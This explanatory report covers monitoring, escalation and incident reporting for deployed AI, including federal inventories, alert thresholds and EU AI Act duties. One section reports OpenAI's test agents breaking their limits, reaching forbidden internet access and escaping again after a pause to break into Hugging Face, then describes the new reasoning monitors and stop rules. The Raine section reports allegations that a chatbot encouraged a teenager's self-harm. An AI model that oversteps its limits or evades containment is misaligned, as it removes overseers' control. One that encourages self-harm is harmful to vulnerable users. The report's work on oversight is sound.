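M-25-21 requires monitoring only for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, health or access to services. Agencies must carry out tests and periodic human reviews of these uses where feasible. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or context. The memorandum doesn't set a frequency for monitoring or a limit on how far performance may fall before someone has to act.

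Some uses, such as hiring decisions, count as high-impact unless an official documents why a particular use is not. In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not", and many argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Managers at the Small Business Administration said their fraud pilot was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. According to FedScoop, the Department of Homeland Security said ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, was not high-impact because it only produced standardised address data.

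In the invented benefits office, payment on a flagged claim stops before an investigator opens the file, so the score is the only basis for the stop, even though managers could argue that the investigator makes the final decision on each claim.

In August 2026, the government's personnel office tried to clarify when AI used in hiring counts as high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) advises that AI which screens or summarises applications is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record. If officials in practice just approve the output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still be exempt from the safeguards (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more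 AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

Kupor's distinction is reasonable, but an agency can apply it only by monitoring what officials do with the output, and a "not high-impact" label removes the duty to monitor. The memo does call for documented reviews and accuracy checks on samples, which would help if agencies do them. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler suggested to FedScoop that agencies instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier to apply but would cover many more systems, including some trivial ones.

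### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the safeguards in place for high-impact uses or end those uses. The 2025 inventory contained 445 such uses, nearly half of them at VA, according to Government Executive (2026). Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That is a poor result for a form meant to show that the safeguards exist, although agencies had to publish the inventories by late January, before the deadline, and a blank field doesn't necessarily mean the safeguard was missing.

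Around the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. VA filled in the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include helping review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA still had not finished a monitoring protocol for its one high-impact use. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. DHS and the departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updates.

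An agency can also waive a safeguard if its chief AI officer finds in writing that applying it would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies have rarely used this option. FedScoop found a waiver at the Department of Energy for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the department had classed as not high-impact.

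### Building a dashboard

Suppose the benefits office has added its fraud score to its inventory and now wants a dashboard for it. The office should start with a harm, in this case honest people going without their money, because starting with the available data usually produces a page about server uptime.

Next it needs a measure that changes when the harm does. One candidate is the share of flagged claims that investigators clear, overriding the software. In a normal week, they clear 60 of 200, or 30%.

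The office then sets a warning limit, at which someone investigates, and an action limit, at which someone intervenes. With 200 claims a week, chance alone typically moves the share by about 3 percentage points (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.032). A warning limit of 37% is about twice that distance above the normal 30%, and an action limit of 40% is about three times. If nothing has changed, chance will push the share to the warning limit about once a year and to the action limit about once a decade.

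These limits detect only departures from normal. Before the office treats 30% as the baseline, it should separately decide whether it is acceptable to stop 60 honest people's payments every week.

In March, when the new form added 160 honest people to the weekly flags, investigators would have cleared 220 of 360 claims, or 61%. The override rate would also reveal the fault that the limit of 250 flags a week misses, in which the software flags 60 honest part-time workers instead of 60 pensioners. If investigators would have cleared 18 of those pensioners, the number of cleared claims would rise from 60 to 102 (60 − 18 + 60) out of 200, or 51%.

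The override rate also needs a lower limit. If investigators clear only 15% of flags, the score may have improved, or they may have stopped reading the files. Someone can find out which by rechecking a random sample of the claims they did not clear.

Finally, each measure needs a named owner and a record of what happened when it last crossed a limit. The finished page might look like this:

| Measure | Now | Warning | Action | Owner | Last crossing and response |
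|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: wrong scores in 100 random rechecks | 11 | 16 | 20 | Data analyst | May: 17 wrong. IT repaired a faulty income import |
| Complaints about stopped payments, per week | 14 | 25 | 40 | Complaints manager | March: 52. Office restored the old form |
| Human overrides: share of flags cleared | 31% | 23% or 37% | 20% or 40% | Head of claims | March: 61%. She suspended automatic holds |
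| Subgroup errors: gap between claimants with disabilities and others, past year | 2 points | 4 points | 6 points | Equality officer | None |
| Time since last full review | 140 days | 150 days | 180 days | Deputy director | January: 155 days. Review finished on day 170 |

The last column is the most useful. If a measure has crossed its warning limit six times and the response each time was "monitoring the situation", either the limit is set wrong or the owner should have done more.

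The six monitoring categories that Rao and colleagues propose are a useful check on the choice of measures. This page covers functionality and some human factors, but has no row for security or for eligible people who give up claiming. The number who give up is hard to measure, so the office might add a yearly survey and accept that the figure will usually be out of date.

### An average that hides a failing group

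The subgroup row is there because of what an overall error rate can hide. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases, 500 of them from group B, and the error rate is 4% for everyone. Then something changes:

| | Cases | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 500 | 20 (4%) | 60 (12%) |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 380 (4%) | 361 (3.8%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 421 (4.2%) |

Errors in group B have tripled, but the overall rate has moved by only 0.2 points. Chance alone typically moves it that much, so a manager could reasonably consider the total normal. If the office had set its action limit at an overall rate of 5%, group B's error rate could have reached almost 28% without an alert (361 + 139 = 500 errors, and 139 / 500 = 27.8%).

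A separate row for group B makes the change obvious, because the group's rate rose by eight points and chance typically moves a rate based on 500 cases by less than one. But if staff recheck 100 random cases a week, only about five come from group B, and collecting 500 would take nearly two years. Until then, the office should print the number of cases beside each rate so that nobody overreacts to two errors in ten cases.

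### What outsiders found in the federal inventories

The federal inventories are a simple public display, with fields for each system's stage, risk class and safeguards. Journalists and researchers have found problems by comparing one version with the next. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had moved 32 out of the riskier class, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and moved eight into it.

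DHS posted its updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version and found several puzzling changes:

- A translation tool for immigration interviews had been in operation since June 2025, although the January inventory gave its stage as "pre-deployment".
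- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard fields. M-25-21 exempts pilots from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and meet other conditions.
- Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had erased safeguard entries that it had previously filled in.
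- ICE had retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond.

M-25-21 generally requires agencies to publish a justification when they decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

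These comparisons exposed wrong labels and missing paperwork. They could not show whether the Hurricane Score was accurate or how often the licence-plate tool misread a plate, because the inventories don't contain error rates. Error rates are also missing for VA's hospital tools. A completed field indicates that someone is supposed to be monitoring the colonoscopy software, but a hospital would need its own dashboard to notice that the software had begun to miss polyps.

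### Easy numbers and false reassurance

Critics argue that dashboards reward whatever is easy to count and reassure managers who should be worried. The federal experience gives this some support. Filling in nine fields is easier than finding out whether a tool harms anyone, and an agency can improve its figures without improving any of its systems. For example, if a department has ten high-impact uses and six meet the requirements, its compliance rate is 60%. It can raise the rate to 100% by reclassifying the other four as not high-impact.

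A count of zero can be just as misleading. VA's patient safety system had no category for AI, so a dashboard using its data would have shown zero AI reports. The office should show missing data as missing, and treat a gap that lasts more than a few weeks like a crossed limit.

Defenders of limits usually argue that they work if crossing one forces someone to act. The April deadline was a fair test of this, because agencies had to comply or stop using the systems. Some agencies paused or withdrew systems, which they probably would not have done in response to a dashboard with no consequences. But the consequences also gave agencies a reason to reclassify systems so that the rule no longer applied. Some of the reclassifications were probably correct, since a records system or an office assistant may never have decided anything important, but people outside the agency can't tell which ones without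 published reasons.

The reply is about half right, because required actions make a dashboard harder to ignore but also more tempting to manipulate. The benefits office can reduce the temptation by requiring a second person to approve any change that a measure's owner makes to its limit, its definition or the system's risk class. The office should record each change in the audit trail. Each month, the head of claims could also read five randomly chosen files of people whose payments stopped. Five files are far too few to produce a reliable statistic, but she may notice a problem that the dashboard doesn't track.

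## Escalation from an alert to a decision

The head of claims at the benefits office has the authority to suspend automatic holds when investigators clear more than 40% of flagged claims. An escalation protocol settles in advance who decides if the rate passes 40% while she is on holiday, how soon they must decide, and what the software does if nobody decides. A participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and Rao and colleagues list the lack of guidance on responding to incidents among the field's gaps.

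### A working protocol

The analyst who receives an alert starts with triage. She checks whether the figure is real or a data error, whether the harm is continuing and how many people it affects. Then she gives the problem a severity level, which determines who decides and how fast. The office's levels might look like this:

| Level | Example | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
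| Critical | The software stops every payment in one district | Duty manager, day or night | 30 minutes | The software suspends automatic holds |
| Serious | Investigators clear more than 40% of flags | Head of claims or her deputy | Two working days, including one for the analyst to tell her | The software suspends automatic holds |
| Moderate | Investigators clear more than 37% of flags | Data analyst | One week | The problem becomes "serious" |
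| Minor | Summaries misspell names | IT department | Next monthly review | The deputy director gets a list of open problems |

The level should also reflect how bad the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. One claimant who faces eviction tomorrow may warrant a higher level than 50 whose payments are a day late. Early information is usually poor, so the analyst should be able to raise the level on her own but need a second person's agreement to lower it.

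For each role in the table, the office needs a name, a deputy and telephone numbers. A committee is a bad choice for critical problems because it can't meet within 30 minutes. The office can also separate the power to stop the system from the power to restart it. Any duty manager could suspend the holds, since a mistaken stop would interrupt fraud checks for a few days at most. Only the head of claims could restart them, once someone has explained the fault.

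The default action determines who is harmed when nobody answers the phone. In a normal week investigators uphold 140 flags, or about 40 in two days. If each claim is worth $400, suspending the holds for a weekend releases about $16,000 in suspect payments, some of which the office can recover. If the office keeps the holds during a fault like the one in March, about 63 honest people go without money over those two days. The office could reasonably prefer to suspend the holds and risk the $16,000. A hospital might choose differently, because switching off a sepsis model overnight could be more dangerous than leaving it on, unless nurses have another way to check patients.

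Before anyone repairs the system, someone should copy the logs, the model and prompt versions, and the affected cases, and suspend any automatic deletion. A hurried repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The office should first tell its own investigators, who will otherwise keep trusting a faulty score, and then notify the claimants, the software firm and, within the legal deadlines, the authorities.

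Someone who did not make the decision should review it within a few weeks and establish when the first sign of the problem appeared, who saw it and how long each step took. The reviewer should also sample alerts that staff closed without action, because a wrong dismissal may cause no visible incident for months.

### Restrict, hand over, roll back or switch off

The decision-maker usually has several options, but only if someone has prepared them.

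| Action | When it suits | What must be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The fault affects one task or group | Separate switches for features, tools and user groups | The fault may be wider than it looks |
| Hand to a human | Cases still need an answer | Trained staff with access to the files | Staff may not cope with the volume |
| Roll back | A recent change caused the fault | The old version, with its prompts, settings and data formats | The old version may have the same fault or lack later repairs |
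| Switch off | The harm is severe or nobody knows the cause | A list of all running copies, and another way to do the work | People lose the service |

The travel company from the earlier example could restrict its chatbot to baggage questions while staff investigate the invented refund rules. If 5% of its million monthly conversations are about refunds, staff would have to handle 50,000 conversations a month. At ten minutes each, that is about 8,300 hours, or full-time work for 52 people. A company with six people in its call centre should have a plain page with the refund policy ready instead.

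Rollback can fail if the provider has retired the old model, or if engineers have changed the database so that the old version can't read it. Even when it works, rollback restores only the software and doesn't undo what the system has already done. A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" For an AI agent, the answer depends on the action. A bank can change a payment date back, but it can't unsend a letter. The company therefore needs a list of what the agent did and, where possible, a way to reverse each kind of action.

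Switching off an agent halfway through a task can cause harm too. If the travel company's agent is stopped after cancelling a passenger's old flight but before booking the new one, the passenger has no flight. For less urgent faults, the agent can finish its current task and take no new ones. In an emergency, staff should stop it at once, withdraw its logins in case other software restarts it, and check the unfinished tasks by hand.

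Organisations rarely publish how long a complete stop takes them. OpenAI's technical report on a security incident in July 2026 is an exception. The company stopped the test runs shortly after it began investigating an alert on July 19. Staff reported on July 23 that everything using the affected family of models had shut down, but on July 29 they found and stopped one more version. If a company with OpenAI's engineers needs ten days to find the last version, a benefits office shouldn't assume it can find all of its own in an afternoon. It can test this with a drill that measures the time from the first telephone call to the last score the system produces.

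### Why staff ignore alerts

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and ten of them are serious, for example because a user is planning to hurt someone. A classifier catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 84 hours, a day's work for about eleven people.

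One of these reviewers reads 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift. On average, fewer than one is serious, and on about two shifts in five none are. She would be right 99% of the time if she dismissed every alert without reading it, so even a diligent reviewer can start skimming.

The company can change the threshold at which the classifier flags a conversation, but every setting has a price:

| Threshold | Serious conversations caught per day | False alerts per day | Staff hours per day |
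|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 6 | 100 | 9 |
| Medium (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 9 | 1,000 | 84 |
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9.9 | 10,000 | 834 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium takes about 25 more staff hours for each additional serious conversation. Lowering it from medium to low takes more than 800 for each, and the reviewers would probably be so bored that they'd miss some of what the classifier found.

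A second-stage review by a slower model greatly reduces the number of alerts that people have to read. If it keeps 95% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, the medium threshold leaves about 59 alerts a day, of which one in seven is serious. Staff can read those in five hours. The second model also discards a serious conversation roughly every other day, or about 160 a year. The company can use some of the time saved to lower the first threshold. With the low threshold and the same second stage, staff get 509 alerts a day, which take 42 hours to read and include 9.4 of the ten serious conversations. That is half the work of the medium threshold alone, with better results, provided that the second model does equally well on the borderline cases that the lower threshold adds.

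But reviewers may also trust the second model too much. If an alert is labelled "probably fiction", a tired reviewer may read the conversation as fiction. Suppose the model wrongly gives that label to ten serious conversations, and a reviewer would recognise eight of them as serious without the label. If she accepts the label half the time without checking, she recognises only four. The company can hide the label until she has recorded her own view. It can also plant known serious cases in the queue and count how many she catches, which is a much better measure than her overall accuracy. However, more careful review takes longer, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring.

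Staff may also leave a system running because the cost of stopping it is certain and the harm is not. The comparison is simple in principle. If p is the chance that the alert is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent and C the cost of stopping, then stopping is worth it when:

p × H > C

If a pause costs $10,000 and would prevent $2 million of damage when an alert is right, it is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 0.5% chance of being right. Pausing is therefore worthwhile even if the alert is wrong 99% of the time. The person on call may still be reluctant to pause if she expects colleagues to complain and nobody to thank her for preventing the damage.

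Weak warnings can add up to a strong one if they reach the same person. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is seriously wrong, and each of three independent warnings is ten times as likely to appear if it is as if it isn't. One warning raises the chance to about 9%, two raise it to 50% and three to 91%. If three teams each receive one warning and don't talk to one another, each sees a 9% chance and may reasonably carry on.

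### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident mainly involved a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The sequence below comes from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both of which OpenAI published on August 26.

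| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent breaking the limits of its test, including forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert were not aware of how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
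| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, preserved its storage, withdrew credentials and blocked known weaknesses. Tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | On July 17 OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests, linked them to the break-in on July 20 and informed Hugging Face. It went public on July 21 |

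The main break-in took place from July 11 to 13, two weeks after on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI did not know about it until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Detection worked at least partly on June 27. The tool raised an alert, and the people who investigated it found the right test but decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats this as one of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Staff who run cybersecurity tests expect suspicious activity, which makes it hard to judge when a test has gone too far and is a reason to write down the limit beforehand.

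On July 5 the staff stopped the tests and fixed what they had found, but the agents got out again through a different weakness the day after the tests resumed. A pause on June 27 might also have achieved little if OpenAI had restarted on the same terms. Before a restart, it is more useful to ask whether anyone understands why the problem arose. The people in charge on July 5 lacked the full understanding that the observations from May could have given them.

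IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) collects criticism from security practitioners. One of them, Jake Williams, calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not add monitoring after it learned that its agents were exploiting the internal service. This is harsh, since he knows the outcome, but his objection doesn't depend on hindsight because OpenAI knew by July 5 which service the agents had attacked. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the accompanying post that they "should have".

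Most of what outsiders know about the early warnings comes from OpenAI. The company commissioned an independent review from METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Forlini. So their review can't establish who knew what in May and June.

OpenAI has since announced clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Its monitors now check the agents' reasoning during such tests and alert security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes from finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building tools to halt tests by type across the organisation, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page. It eventually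 aims to shut down tests with severe problems without any human involvement.

Under the 30-minute rule, someone needs a reason to continue the test, whereas on June 27 someone needed a reason to stop it. This seems the most valuable of the changes, though its value depends on which alerts OpenAI classes as most severe. Jeff Brown of IANS says the intrusion spread inside Hugging Face in under 13 hours, so a pause within an hour would have made a large difference.

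OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so it is less clear how well they would do on an unfamiliar problem.

### Tumbler Ridge

Some alerts concern a user who may be dangerous, and the possible responses include calling the police. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. The attack injured 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

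OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it has a system for detecting banned users who return.

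In April, families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR). British Columbia sued later that month (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

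The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that leaders overruled them. The September complaints add that the decision lay with Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, and that Altman ratified it. The complaint that Bond quotes makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand.

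OpenAI disputes this account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. He said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no role. The statements Bond quotes don't address what the investigators recommended. According to The Logic, The Wall Street Journal had reported that staff discussed the conversations and decided against a referral because they saw no credible and immediate threat.

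No court has yet decided who is right. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI asked the federal court in California on December 7 to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn potential victims. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. On December 3, a judge had refused to keep all of the conversations sealed, so the public may soon be able to check some of these claims.

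The refusals may help OpenAI's defence, but they are also a signal that a monitoring system could use. It could count refusals on a violent topic and send the user's whole history to a reviewer after the twentieth. The published figures don't show how many refusals came before the ban.

An audit trail that recorded the decision and any dissent would settle much of the dispute, whichever account is correct. Even if the plaintiffs are wrong about Lehane, the person who decides should not also be responsible for the company's reputation.

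Banning the user was probably the easiest decision, but it only ended one set of conversations. It did not make anyone in Tumbler Ridge safer, and OpenAI lost track of someone it had reason to worry about. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

### Adam Raine

Some users are also a danger mainly to themselves. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody stepped in. It also alleges that the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

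OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court in November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards and that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT. Both the complaint and the reply rely on selections from the same long record of conversations, and neither is a court finding.

If the parents are right about the flags, this failure differed from the one in Tumbler Ridge, where the alert reached human reviewers. A classifier that scores messages but has no way to alert a person can only change what the chatbot writes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, described a process in which a small trained team reviewed threats to others and could refer them to the police. The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature"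 of conversations with ChatGPT.

That exclusion is easy to defend, because a police officer at the door may frighten a suicidal teenager, who may never confide in anyone again. But a company can alert people other than the police. In autumn 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to their child's. If the system and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parents. It gives them only the information they need to keep the child safe, and they can't read the conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) also announced a trusted contact for adults, whom the user chooses in advance.

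These measures help only some users, because a teenager can avoid linking his account and for some children the parents are the problem. But the measures do give reviewers an option between showing a helpline number and calling the police.

### When to call the police

Under OpenAI's April 2026 policy, automated systems flag a conversation and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case to a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

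"Imminent and credible" resembles the standard that OpenAI applied in June 2025, but the company now reads it more loosely and no longer requires a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the shooter's first account. She said only that the changes were made in the "past several months", and the company did not answer when Global News asked exactly when they took effect.

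Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, accepts that companies should help protect people from imminent harm, but wants "appropriate thresholds", Global News reported. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that making chatbot companies liable for failing to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage more corporate surveillance. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he compares such a duty to asking Google to monitor people's emails and report on them. The comparison is fair on privacy, but OpenAI already scans conversations for violence, so the dispute is more about what it should do with the results.

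The example with a million daily conversations supports the case for caution. About 50 harmless conversations reach human reviewers each day after the second-stage model. If the reviewers refer every user they have some doubt about, they might wrongly refer one in five, sending the police to ten harmless people a day, or 3,650 a year. With a strict standard they might wrongly refer one in 50, or 365 a year, but they would also miss more dangerous people. Most of the users behind the "serious" conversations would probably never attack anyone either.

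A mistaken visit can do serious harm, especially if armed officers meet someone in a mental health crisis. People with violent thoughts may also stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have pointed them to a doctor. A company that faces a large fine for a missed attack and nothing for a needless report will send the report, so penalties can push companies to report too much. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which opposes the Canadian legislation on chatbots, argues that fines of up to 3% of global revenue can have this effect.

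The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police know things the company doesn't. OpenAI can read a description of a shooting but can't tell whether the writer has a gun or whether a neighbour complained about her last month. A referral also doesn't have to lead to an arrest. Some employees apparently thought the company was too cautious about making referrals. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from May about staff who raised alarms over threats that OpenAI had not passed on.

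It makes sense to set a separate threshold for each step. A second look by a trained reviewer takes a few minutes and exposes the user's words to one more person, so its threshold can be low. A call to the police can change someone's life, so it should need much stronger grounds. OpenAI's looser criteria seem reasonable on this view, since few people who plan an attack will describe the target, the means and the date to a chatbot.

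Tumbler Ridge alone is a poor guide to where the threshold for contacting police should be, because everyone now knows how that case ended. To judge the threshold, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned in the same months whose owners hurt nobody. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows that such counts are possible for other harms. It gives 126,597 reports about child exploitation for the first half of 2026. A similar figure for threats of violence, with the share that police considered worth pursuing, would reveal much more about the threshold than the policy's wording does.

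A company that changes its threshold also has to decide what to do about the cases it closed under the old one. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would review previously flagged cases and report any that met the new standard. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

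## Legal duties to monitor and report incidents

OpenAI set its own threshold for telling the police about a dangerous user, but some laws now specify when a company must tell a public authority about harm done by an AI system itself. The EU AI Act imposes the broadest such duties. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor those systems after sale and report serious incidents. High-risk systems include software that public bodies use to grant or withdraw benefits.

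### The monitoring plan

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, so a firm that only answers complaints would not comply. Providers must use this data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements and whether it needs correcting. Where relevant, they must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. In the benefits office, this would include the licensed language model that writes the summaries. Monitoring should be proportionate to the risk, and providers that already have similar plans under product-safety law can add the AI monitoring to those.

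The provider writes this down in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. For the fraud software, a useful plan would list the data each office sends every month (the number of flags, the share of flags that investigators clear, and the version of the claim form). It would also name the person who compares the data across offices and specify what result would require the firm to issue a correction.

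Deployers hold most of these figures, but Article 72 says only that they "may" provide data. Article 26 requires a deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority. The benefits office would therefore have to report such risks and incidents, but not necessarily share its routine outcome labels. A provider that wants the labels should ask for them in the instructions or the contract. Police forces don't have to hand over sensitive operational data.

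The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced that template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation, but an authority that receives plans in many different formats will find it hard to see what any of them lacks. The guidance may also arrive only three months before the first providers need it.

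### What counts as a serious incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms below.

| Harm | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days |
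| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that a malfunction can be a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy or downtime. A malfunction counts as a cause of harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even when a person made the final decision. If software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly harmed the patient. Serious harm to health includes anything that puts a person in hospital.

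It is harder to decide which breaches of fundamental rights to report. According to the Commission's draft, a provider should report only those that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", because the Commission wants to keep authorities from receiving too many reports that require no action. The draft elsewhere gives a loan refused because of a wrong credit score as an example of indirect harm, but a single refusal would not be reportable under this test.

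The benefits office's March error shows how a provider could argue that it need not report an incident under this definition. Over six weeks, the software would wrongly stop 960 payments. Nobody dies, so the duty to report depends on whether the stops breached people's rights on a large scale. The software firm could argue that they did not, because the draft's examples involve systems that exclude or misidentify people by ethnicity, gender or neighbourhood, whereas this error affects people with several part-time jobs. It could also blame the office's new form, because the draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism of undefined terms in the definition.

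### When the clock starts

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines are outer limits that run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack at the bottom of the queue, and the caller dies on June 1. If a review on July 20 first connects the death with the software, the ten days end on July 30. A provider that never checks outcomes might never become aware of an incident, so Article 73 depends heavily on the monitoring that Article 72 requires.

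The first report can be incomplete, which makes the two-day limit more realistic. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission even if it takes none. Meanwhile, the provider investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. During the investigation, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authority. The Commission lists software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. A provider that wants to roll back within the hour should therefore save the faulty version and contact the authority before doing so.

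The guidance missed the Act's deadline of August 2, 2025. The notice that accompanied the draft, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), is dated September 26, 2025, and the Commission invited comments until November 7. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026. At the end of May 2026, the Commission's page still had only the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Providers can use the draft to prepare, but the Commission may change it.

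### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The July 2026 amendments postponed the main high-risk rules for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. They postponed the rules for AI safety components in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

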